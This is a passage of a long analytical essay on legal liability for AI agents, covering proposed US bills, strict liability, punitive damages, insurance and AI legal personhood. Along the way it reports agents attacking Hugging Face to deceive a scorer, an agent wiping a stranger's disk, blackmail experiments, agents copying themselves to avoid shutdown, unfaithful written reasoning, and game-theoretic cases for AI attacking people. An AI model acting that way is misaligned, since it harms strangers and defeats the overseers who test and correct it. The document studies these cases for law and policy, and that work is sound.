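Experiments support that caution. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample multiple-choice questions arranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions even when it was wrong, and they gave plausible justifications while almost never mentioning the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A juror who had only the written reasoning would usually have been wrong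 about what caused the answer.

A model can often answer short questions like those without writing anything down. An agent planning a break-in over many hours has to keep track of passwords, failed attempts and other agents' jobs, and it does much of this in writing. Its notes are probably a better guide to its plan than a model's explanation is to why it chose (A), but they may still be a poor guide to why the agent adopted that plan.

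Courts have a similar problem with people, who also invent reasons for what they do. Jurors can't observe an intention, so they have to infer it from conduct. Investigators can put a model back in the same situation with one fact changed, which they could never do with a human defendant. Salib relies on this method. The control versions of the blackmail experiments support his claim that the acts were purposeful, at least in the behaviourist sense, and they are better evidence than anything the models wrote. But such experiments can also suggest that a purpose is due as much to the setup as to the model. OpenAI's later tests, which used the instructions and software from its public products, suggested this.

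Written reasoning can also help the defence. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software after concluding that it was in a simulation. A human who sincerely believed this would not think he was entering anyone's computer without permission, much as Morissette thought the bomb casings he took were abandoned. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and carried on, which would be much worse for a human defendant. If courts accept such text as proof of guilt, they should also accept it as proof of an honest mistake. That would give developers a reason to train models to write down innocent explanations.

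For now, written reasoning is more useful as evidence about the people who could have read it. An employee who reads an agent's plan to enter another company's servers and does nothing has the knowledge that prosecutors could not otherwise find. A company that responded by having nobody read the records would be taking a risk, because American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Under this rule, called wilful blindness, a company that switched off its monitoring to stay ignorant would be in a worse position than one whose monitor missed the attack.

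### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced a bill on 1 October that would change the CFAA itself. A Taiwanese news report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), summarises its main provisions. It covers both the operators of AI agents and their developers, and it would make each of them liable in criminal and civil law:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
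- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.
- The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences under the CFAA.

The rule for developers is the more radical change. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could commit a crime without intending a break-in, knowing about it or consciously risking one. OpenAI would have had trouble denying the first half of the test, since it was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Lau and colleagues describe voluntary practices that several federal agencies published in October for testing agents. These include limiting agents'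 network access and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach. A jury could use these practices to judge whether the safeguards were reasonable.

It is less clear what state of mind an operator must have to be liable. In 葉's summary, the operator must *know* what its agent will do, and the agent is the one that behaves recklessly. Roll Call reported that Hawley's plan would make users liable for reckless deployment, which would require only that the user ignored a serious risk. The difference would matter to the ticket company whose agent wiped a retired teacher's disk. The company had no idea that its agent would do this, so it would not be liable under the first version. Under the second, it might be liable if it had read the reports about PocketOS and still let the agent search its old files for passwords.

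Murphy said that the executives responsible should be punished, possibly with prison. Prison would be a severe penalty for failing to take reasonable care, which in most areas of American law leads only to damages. One defence is that a rich company may treat damages as a cost of doing business, while its chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence himself. But the rule as summarised would apply equally to a student who releases a capable agent without adequate safeguards. Limiting prison to reckless developers, and leaving careless ones to civil suits, would remove much of the unfairness.

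State enforcement may matter as much as the mental state requirement. Only the federal government can prosecute under the CFAA today, so Patel's priorities largely determine who risks prosecution. Under the bill, a state attorney general such as Bonta could bring a case even if the Justice Department had no interest in it.

The bill is still a proposal. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse described only plans to do so. Like the AI LEAD Act, it has until January 2027 to pass in this Congress, and Hawley's enthusiasm for new AI rules puts him at odds with Trump and much of his own party. Even if it passes, its criminal provisions could not apply to the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were not crimes at the time.

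## Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance for harms too large to pay for

If an AI developer takes reasonable care and its agent still hurts a stranger, negligence law usually leaves the stranger with the loss. Strict liability would move the loss to the developer. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares building the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are both already subject to strict liability.

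### Why make a careful developer pay?

Developers control how much risk they create partly by deciding whether to release a system at all, and negligence law does little to influence that decision. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that American courts would not treat not building a system as a reasonable precaution. If he is right, the retired teacher whose disk the ticket agent wiped would struggle to argue that releasing the agent was itself careless.

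Suppose a developer has taken every precaution a court would ask for, but its new agent is still expected to do $50 million of harm to strangers while earning the developer $30 million. Under negligence law, the developer releases the agent and keeps the $30 million. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $20 million, so it has a reason to wait until it can make the agent safer, perhaps by a method courts don't yet know about.

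Victims also have trouble proving what a developer should have done. In 1944 a California judge, Roger Traynor, argued that a bottler should pay a waitress injured by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle even if she couldn't show what it had done wrong. He wrote that manufacturing processes were "frequently valuable secrets" that the public could not see or understand (quoted in Lawfare). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, makes the same argument for a model bill on catastrophic harm, because a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. If a system rewrites itself, even its developer may not know which precaution would have worked.

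Courts might be able to impose strict liability without a new statute. In The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the business law professor Deven Desai cites a British case of 1868, in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The judges held that anyone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the damage. Desai thinks a lawyer could use this principle against a company that loses control of software it meant to keep in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other computers.

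The modern American rule covers activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Omohundro's argument supports the claim that the risk remains despite reasonable care, at least until somebody finds a design that reliably counteracts the drives. The requirement of physical harm is harder to meet. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not injure anyone or burn anything down.

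The activity must also be uncommon, and AI is now very widely used. Desai thinks lawyers could still make a strong case against a rogue system that most people can't access. OpenAI's internal research model fits that description quite well, but an agent that thousands of businesses rent does not, and it may hurt more people.

Congress could remove these doubts. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that Congress has already created strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor, encouraged senators to impose strict liability on AI developers too, Roll Call reported.

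### When the harm is larger than the company

Strict liability does little for victims when the developer cannot pay the damages it owes. The economist Steven Shavell showed that a defendant's inability to pay also weakens deterrence. As *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) summarises his argument, someone who cannot pay in full will disregard any liability beyond what he owns.

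Suppose that training and releasing a system creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss is

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

If the victims could reach only $100 billion of the developer's assets, the most it can expect to pay is

0.001 × $100 billion = $0.1 billion

That is 1% of the harm it expects to cause. Other people bear the remaining $9.9 billion.

Now suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $1 billion on safety. This would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, but the developer's own expected liability by only $0.05 billion. A company that considered only its liability would not spend the money, even under strict liability.

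### Weil's proposal

Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge the developer for the large risk while it can still pay. Courts add these damages to a victim's compensation, usually because the defendant behaved very badly. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists them with the other two parts of his framework, strict liability and compulsory insurance.

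*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part instead of telling its supervisors. Some of these people become ill and sue. Weil thinks this outcome was fairly lucky, because the system revealed that it would hurt people for its goal by causing harm that left the courts functioning and the defendant able to pay. Its makers could not have been confident, when they released it, that the harm would be this limited.

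If releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he would make the company pay a millionth of the value extinction would destroy. That comes to $80 billion, spread over all related cases, counting only the eight billion people now alive and valuing each life at $10 million.

In the $10 trillion example, suppose the developer can also expect two smaller incidents, equally serious and equally closely related to the catastrophe. Each would carry half of the missing $9.9 billion:

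$9.9 billion ÷ 2 = $4.95 billion

The developer would pay this on top of compensation for the incident. The $1 billion safety measure would then save the developer $5 billion, so it would have a good reason to spend the money.

Real incidents will not be so conveniently alike, so Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, in a particular case:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for, here $9.9 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss from the smaller incidents. EP is an elasticity that measures how far the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes steps to prevent the plaintiff's kind of injury. EP is 1 if halving the injuries also halves the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it cuts that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the smaller harms.

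Suppose one agent copies itself to a stranger's server to avoid shutdown, another double-books a hotel, and the losses are equal. Preventing the first kind of incident would probably do much more to prevent a catastrophe. If the elasticities are 1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the average is 0.6. Punitive damages still total $9.9 billion, but the server's owner receives $8.25 billion and the hotel receives $1.65 billion.

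A developer might try to save money by preventing the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula partly accounts for this. If only one small incident is expected instead of two, the developer owes the whole $9.9 billion for that one.

To estimate N, Weil would have experts test whether a system can cause particular kinds of catastrophe and, if it can, how likely it is to do so. He also suggests looking at its tendency to seek power, its resistance to shutdown and its capacity to modify itself. The system's drives to seek power and resist shutdown would then affect the size of the damages as well as whether the harm was foreseeable. Juries would have to rely on what a reasonable developer could have known at the time.

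### Where the calculation breaks down

The example assumes that somebody knows the chance of catastrophe. If one expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, damages per incident would be $4.95 billion under the first estimate and $49.5 million under the second. Tests would only partly narrow this range, since models may behave better when they detect signs of testing. Weil replies that a jury need only choose a figure within the range a reasonable person could have reached.

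It also assumes that the developer can pay the punitive damages, which is true when two incidents are expected. But if there were only a 5% chance of a single smaller incident, the developer would have to pay $198 billion in damages for it, about twice what it has. Whenever the chance is below roughly 10%, the damages exceed what the developer has, so it is judgment-proof again.

Damages of any kind also require someone to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive decided against it, at least at first. The prospect of several billion dollars might have changed his mind, though it would be odd for a company to receive that much for being broken into.

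Weil acknowledges that American law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so they are not available for ordinary negligence or where a developer was careful. He also says no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. He thinks courts have the power to change both rules but could not do so for AI alone, so legislation is more likely.

I doubt that legislation would be enough. The Supreme Court reads the Constitution as limiting punitive damages, and Newfront, an insurance broker, notes that the Court has generally favoured awards of less than ten times the compensation. If the smaller incident did $50 million of damage, a punitive award of $4.95 billion would be 99 times the compensation. The incident would have to do $550 million of damage for the same award to be only nine times the compensation. The Court has allowed exceptions, but it also ruled in 2007 that a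 jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's formula is mostly about people outside the lawsuit who have not been harmed yet.

Businesses already complain about much smaller awards. The Institute for Legal Reform (2023), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, calls large punitive awards arbitrary and unpredictable. A formula would make them less arbitrary only if the experts on each side came up with similar numbers.

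### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would need a policy before training such a system and again before deploying it, and could not go ahead if no insurer offered an affordable one.

Insurance covering the full harm would make the most difference to small companies. Take a start-up with $1 billion in assets whose system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, the start-up expects to pay at most $1 million. An insurer covering the full amount would have to charge at least $20 million to break even. The start-up would then pay for the risk in advance, and could lower its premium by convincing the insurer that its system had become safer.

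Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In the $10 trillion example, another $20 billion of cover would raise the expected payment only from $0.1 billion to $0.12 billion. So insurance helps with harms that would bankrupt a start-up, but does very little about the ones that worry Weil most.

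Trout also judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a sudden $20 billion bill, but that smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI's survival would have depended on whether its investors put in more money or tried to withdraw. His figures date from 2025, and the leading start-ups have grown much larger since.

Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that being judgment-proof was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Both are in a race, and a start-up that falls behind may fail long before any rare disaster happens. An insurer isn't in that race and could demand the same minimum precautions from every competitor. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has an interest in this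 conclusion, although he says the company did not pay for the research. His point about racing still seems right.

Insurance can also make people careless. Insurers try to prevent this by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting what they insure and charging more for higher risks. Trout reports that they sometimes fail, and that some have charged too little to win customers or encouraged box-ticking that protects against lawsuits more than accidents. He therefore prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders.

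### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 already does something like this for American nuclear power. It caps the industry's liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to it, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). In return, a plant's operator is liable without proof of fault and must carry insurance, according to Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Only the operator is liable, so victims don't have to work out whether to pursue it or the firm that made a faulty valve.

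A pool called American Nuclear Insurers provides the first layer of cover and sends engineers to inspect the plants. If an accident uses that up, the operators of all large US reactors have to contribute to a second layer, so an accident at a badly run plant can cost the operators of well-run ones a good deal of money. The two layers total about $16 billion.

This gives the operators a reason to watch each other, and so does the risk that one bad accident would damage them all. They set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the utility's chief executive lost his job.

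In 2024 Trout proposed a similar system for events in which AI causes a catastrophe or easily could have. He wanted a cap on liability because insurers can't cover an unlimited risk. He also argued that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would only reduce developers' activity, without making them more careful. Someone who thinks the activity itself is too dangerous might consider that reduction a good reason to raise the cap.

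The nuclear system would be hard to copy for AI. More than 90 American reactors can share the cost of an accident, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". For example, it isn't obvious whether the events at OpenAI from May to July 2026 were one incident or several. A reactor also doesn't redesign itself between inspections, but a self-modifying agent might, so an insurer would have to keep inspecting the agent or refuse to cover unapproved changes.

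*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also concludes from nuclear disasters that only governments can ensure full compensation once claims exceed what private insurers can pay. Trout suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on the risk they create, which is in effect a tax on risk. I find this more promising than Weil's punitive damages because developers would pay every year, whether or not a small incident led to a lawsuit. The government would still have to estimate the risk.

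### What insurers cover now

Few insurance policies mentioned AI when Trout surveyed the market in late 2025. Brokers generally expected ordinary business policies to cover the small accidents seen so far, and courts tend to side with the customer when the wording is unclear. The ticket company might therefore be covered for its agent's mistakes simply because its insurer had not thought to exclude them.

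Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI, and some insurers had already written their own. If these exclusions become common, the ticket company will have to buy special cover or run its agent uninsured.

Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. If a company has a $5 million limit per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million, not $250 million. An agent running in thousands of copies could easily cause 50 lawsuits with one mistake.

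### The CLAIM Act and the override of state law

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A third party such as the retired teacher could therefore sue the developer without having to show that anyone made a mistake.

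Trahan published the text as a discussion draft, a stage before a formal bill. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed her own plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Both proposals have better prospects in the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027, but President Trump could veto either.

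In September, Senate negotiators drafted another proposal that would override state AI laws, which could reduce companies' liability. It would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The override's effect would depend on its scope, because most American liability law is state law. If it removed only statutes written specifically for AI, the teacher could still sue for negligence, but the developer might again be able to argue that the AI acted by itself, a defense California now forbids. If it also removed ordinary negligence claims about AI, it would exempt companies from most of the lawsuits they now face. The federal duty of care would make up for this only if victims could sue under it. The nuclear industry also received a limit on its liability, but had to accept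 strict liability and compulsory insurance in exchange.

OpenAI has publicly described what it wants from Congress only in general terms. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties and would work on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not say whether the company wanted protection from lawsuits. On 29 September AI executives signed a White House statement that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral commitment does not by itself entitle people harmed by AI to a legal remedy.

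### Objections

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that liability could bring the dynamism of American software "to a dramatic halt". Software companies have grown with little fear of liability lawsuits, partly because most liability law deals with physical harm. But LawAI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argues that liability can reduce risk cheaply without discouraging innovation, especially when nobody is sure how large the risk is.

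Both can be right about different products. The agent that would earn its developer $30 million and do $50 million of harm should probably not be released if nobody else gains from it. But if it is also worth $60 million more to its customers than they pay, the world is $40 million better off with it, and strict liability might still keep it off the market. The developer could raise the price, but it can rarely charge for all the good its product does. This is a stronger reason to subsidise useful research, or to cap liability as Trout suggests, than to leave the $50 million loss with strangers who gained nothing.

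Smaller firms might not survive the cost of compulsory insurance. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would exempt start-ups and users. Exempting start-ups protects competition, but they are the companies least able to pay for harm they cause. Weil's idea of basing the requirement on a system's capabilities seems better, because start-ups would need little cover for harmless products but would still have to insure dangerous ones.

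If only the developer is liable, the ticket company has less reason to keep old passwords away from its agent. Trout replies that users can do less to prevent accidents as systems become more autonomous, so liability should shift towards developers. The ticket company could do little to stop the agent from rewriting itself, but it could have kept the password file out of the agent's reach. Exclusive liability would work better if the developer could recover part of the money from a careless customer.

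Even under strict liability, a victim must also prove which system hurt her. If an agent has falsified its records, or a copy of it is running on a computer nobody can trace, she may not know whom to sue.

The most serious objection to relying on liability is that a catastrophe could destroy the courts that would award damages. Weil's proposal tries to deal with this by charging for the risk beforehand, but it depends on smaller incidents happening first. He accepts that it would not work well if the people running AI companies expected few such incidents, and that companies might learn to prevent them without preventing the catastrophe. He is not sure that any politically realistic policy would do much about dangers that give no warning.

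## Proposals to make the AI itself legally answerable

Someone harmed by an AI now has to find a person or company to sue. Some scholars and lawmakers would let victims sue the AI instead. If the ticket agent were a legal person, the retired teacher whose disk it wiped could sue it without showing which company had been careless. However, she could collect damages only if the agent had assets of its own.

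### How a company can owe duties

In 1892 a London bootmaker called Aron Salomon sold his business to a new company. He owned 20,001 of its 20,007 shares and ran it much as before. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make him pay its debts. The House of Lords ruled in 1896 that he did not have to, because the company was a separate legal person.

A company can owe money without having a mind or a body. It owns property that creditors can seize, and certain people's acts count as its own, so a judge who wants the company to do something knows whom to order.

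Lawyers disagree about what makes something a legal person. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes the orthodox theory, which defines a legal person as anything that has legal rights or duties. That definition already includes ships and cities. The bundle theory treats personhood as a collection of separate rights and burdens, such as owning property or being liable. This theory suits the argument about AI better, because a legislature could let an AI agent hold a bank account without letting it vote.

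Chesterman separates two reasons for granting legal personhood. The instrumental reason is that it is useful, as with companies, and the inherent reason is that the entity deserves it, which for an AI would probably depend on consciousness. An instrumental reason is enough for accountability, so a legislature could make an AI pay damages without deciding whether it can be morally to blame. Personhood would also remove the main obstacle to Hallevy's idea of convicting an AI directly, though a court would still need some way to punish it.

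Chesterman thinks the comparison with companies fails because companies are groups of people, and investigators can ultimately trace a company's decisions to some of them, whereas there may be no person who made an AI's decision.

### From a software trustee to electronic persons

Solum (1992) considered whether an AI could be a legal person in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, at a time when no program was close to making the question a practical one. According to *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, he first asked what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit. To the objection that an AI trustee could not compensate anyone for money it lost, Solum replied that it could be insured. Insurance would protect the beneficiaries, but an insurer could just as easily cover a human or a company that used the AI,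 so insurance alone is not a reason to make the AI a legal person.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register. It also asked the Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a special legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

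The EU's Economic and Social Committee opposed the idea that year, warning that makers would have less reason to prevent harm if liability moved to their robots. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against it. They thought the Parliament had overrated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also rejected each existing model for such a status. If robots were persons in the way humans are, they would acquire human rights, such as a right to be paid. If they were persons in the way companies or trusts are, there would have to be people behind them, and electronic personhood was supposed to make that unnecessary.

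The Commission never proposed electronic persons. In October 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

### Companies that software runs

An AI might not need a new legal status if it could take control of an ordinary company. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that the law on limited liability companies (LLCs) already allowed something close to this:

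1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She resigns, which leaves a company with no members and software in charge.

Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, examined the law of New York and other states and concluded that a company with no members would not survive. But in a second version of Bayern's proposal, the founder makes two such companies members of each other before she leaves, so each still has a member, though not a human one. Scherer accepted that a loophole of some kind existed.

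Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, took Bayern's argument seriously and found it alarming. He thought companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime, where having nobody to imprison helps most. Closing the loophole in one state would achieve little, because companies can move to another, and states compete for the fees companies pay. LoPucki also pointed out that American governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. Brensing credits the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 with partly fixing this by requiring companies to report their real owners, but the US Treasury exempted American companies from that requirement in March 2025.

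Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, is considering a more open version of the idea. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues for an "artificial intelligence company". John Nay runs an AI business, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Nay argued in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly stop an AI from operating a company. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez has said that an AI probably could not *start* an LLC in Delaware because the procedure has too many "human touches". Both claims could be true, since Bayern's method relies on a human founder.

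The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would allow these companies only in a supervised 30-month trial. An existing Delaware business would set up and solely own each company. The business would have to prove that it and the new company had enough capital, report adverse events, open its records to audit and swear that it could shut the agent down. It would stay subject to criminal and consumer protection law.

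Spotlight Delaware reports that the attraction for businesses is the liability shield, which would normally stop the AI company's creditors from pursuing its owner. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, the owner would lose this protection if it gave the company too little capital or used the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law.

The bill would also exempt many of the records that businesses give the state from freedom of information requests (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The companies would still be accountable, by Bovens's definition, to the committee running the trial, but a journalist or a victim might have trouble finding out what an agent had done.

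In November nobody had yet introduced the draft bill in the legislature, but it already had critics in Washington. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that House Oversight Committee chair James Comer wrote to the governor on 26 October asking for documents.

Argentina's government sent its Congress a bolder bill in May 2026, under which a company run by AI would not need any shareholders. Such companies would have to put the word "Automated" in their names, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. But even the most autonomous kind would need a human representative to sign for it and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). The promoter's guarantee would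 be most useful at the beginning, and anyone harmed by the company five years later would probably depend on the company's own assets for compensation. The bill was still before Congress in July.

### An owner behind an empty company

The main objection to making AI a legal person is that people would use it to avoid paying for harm, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017. For example, a car maker whose vehicle hit a pedestrian could tell her to sue the vehicle. If the vehicle owned nothing, she would get no money even if she won.

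Owners have done this with ordinary companies. In the 1960s, a New Yorker, William Carlton, had ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000. When one of the taxis badly injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court ruled that the company's lack of money was not enough reason to let him claim against Carlton personally.

Carlton needed paperwork and two taxis for each company, but someone with an AI model could create thousands of companies at almost no cost. If an owner keeps $5 million in one AI company, a victim who loses $2 million can recover all of it. If the owner divides the same money among 100 companies, each has $50,000, and the victim recovers only 2.5% of her loss. A rule requiring every company to have $50,000 would not help her, because each company already meets it.

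Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank adds a second problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). If all 100 companies run on the same model, one defect can make them all cause harm at once. An insurance pool can't spread that risk, because every member would need a payout at the same time. Zucca concludes that the developer's incentives matter most, but that the developer bears only a small part of the harm under present rules.

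Supporters reply that a legal identity gives victims someone to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote in Fortune that it creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026), President Javier Milei said he would rather have a claim against an AI's assets than no protection at all.

But those are seldom the only choices, because the teacher can already sue the ticket company and the developer, both of which have assets. She would lose nothing if the AI became an extra defendant, but if it replaced them she would be worse off unless it had more money than they did. Milei's argument is strongest for what Leibo and colleagues call an orphan, an AI whose owner has died or disappeared. A rule that made AI companies hold assets might help an orphan's victims, provided someone had set up the company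 before the owner vanished.

Brensing tries to keep the advantages of making the AI legally answerable without shielding its owner from liability. In his design, the AI acts through an operating company with a restricted purpose, owned by a holding company that is under human control and ultimately liable. This protects victims as long as the holding company has money. But people would still pay for the AI's mistakes, so the AI wouldn't really be answering for itself.

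Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He doubts that even commerce requires AI personhood, because the law already accepts contracts that software makes on someone's behalf without treating the software as a party. Victims would gain more from strict duties of oversight and compulsory funds to pay claims. That seems right for current systems, since nearly all of them have an owner who can be found.

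### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein favour some AI rights for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* they consider future systems that plan strategically and have goals that conflict with human goals. People would have reason to switch off or retrain such a system, which would give the system, if it knew this, reason to act first.

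Salib and Goldstein treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. With invented payoffs, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

They would let such systems make contracts, own property and sue when someone wrongs them. The two sides could then trade, and an attack would end the trade. Suppose peace and trade are worth 3 a year to each side, and there is a 90% chance each year that the relationship continues. An AI that keeps the peace can expect

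3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30

An AI that attacks gets 5 in the first year and 1 a year after that, because people fight back:

5 + (0.9 × 1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 14

Keeping the peace is worth more than twice as much. A promise not to switch the AI off would be less convincing than trade, because people would gain little from keeping the promise.

This could also deal with the problem of a defendant that has no assets. An AI that had earned money could pay damages from it and would have something to lose by breaking the law.

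But the calculation depends heavily on how likely the relationship is to continue. If that chance is only 30% each year, attacking is worth more than peace, at about 5.4 compared with 4.3. Attacking also becomes the better option if the AI no longer needs what people sell, or becomes strong enough to win outright. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has the same limit. So the proposal may work best with AI systems that are roughly as powerful as people, and worst with the much more powerful systems that people would fear most.

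Hoel and Aguirre (2026) object in *The Rights Monster* that giving AI almost any rights would lead towards people losing power to it. Property rights are a particular worry if Omohundro was right that AI systems would have a drive to gather resources, because such a system could then do so lawfully and without limit. A legislature could cap what an AI may own, but the cap might be hard to enforce if the AI can open another company.

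Experience so far doesn't settle whether lawful options keep agents from breaking the law. Claude Mythos 5 stopped looking for phone money once it found an email provider that didn't require a number. But the invented ticket agent had a payment card and rented twenty machines, then broke into another. An agent with access to a market has less reason to steal, but it still has some reason when the market can't supply what it seeks.

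### Duties without personhood

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents duties but not rights. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they propose that developers design agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse users' instructions to break them. They particularly worry about "AI henchmen", which would do anything their employer asked and, unlike human henchmen, would not fear prison. The law could treat an AI agent as a "legal actor", meaning something that has legal duties, whether or not it is a person.

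A legislature could impose legal duties on an AI agent without giving it rights, although the two usually go together. For example, it could declare that an agent must not access a computer without permission. People would still enforce the rule, by suing or penalising the developer or deployer of an agent that broke it.

Giving AI agents legal duties might fill a gap in the law of vicarious liability. An agent that broke a duty would have committed a wrong, which a court could attribute to the company as it does an employee's. The court would not need to find an engineer who intended a break-in, or assume that the agent had money to pay damages. Lawmakers would still have to make the company expressly liable, since a duty on the agent doesn't automatically make its owner liable.

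Chesterman describes a related option, in which an AI may act for a person in areas such as trading or logistics but never in its own name. The person is always liable for what the AI does. Outsiders can still rely on what the AI agrees to, which is the useful part of personhood.

Making agents obey a legal duty is harder. Many of the July agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on with it. An agent can know that something is illegal and still have no strong tendency to avoid it. The duty is then useful mainly as a standard for judging whoever trained or released the agent.

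### Whether penalties would deter an AI

Human executives obey the law partly because they could go to prison. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Argentina's bill on the ground that an AI can't be imprisoned. Milei pointed out in reply that Harari had also called bankruptcy the equivalent of death for an AI and said an AI would do everything to avoid it. Milei thought a company facing death for misconduct should be more careful than an executive facing prison.

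Omohundro's argument partly supports each of these proposals. A system that needs to keep running and keep its resources has something a court can threaten to take away. But the system might protect it not only by obeying the law but also by hiding its money, copying itself to another country or interfering with the evidence.

The agents in July thought they faced a threat of this kind, disqualification by the scorer. The threat influenced them, but many responded by trying to deceive the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. They might have given up if they could not have escaped the penalty, but they thought they could evade it, which gave them a reason to attack the enforcer.

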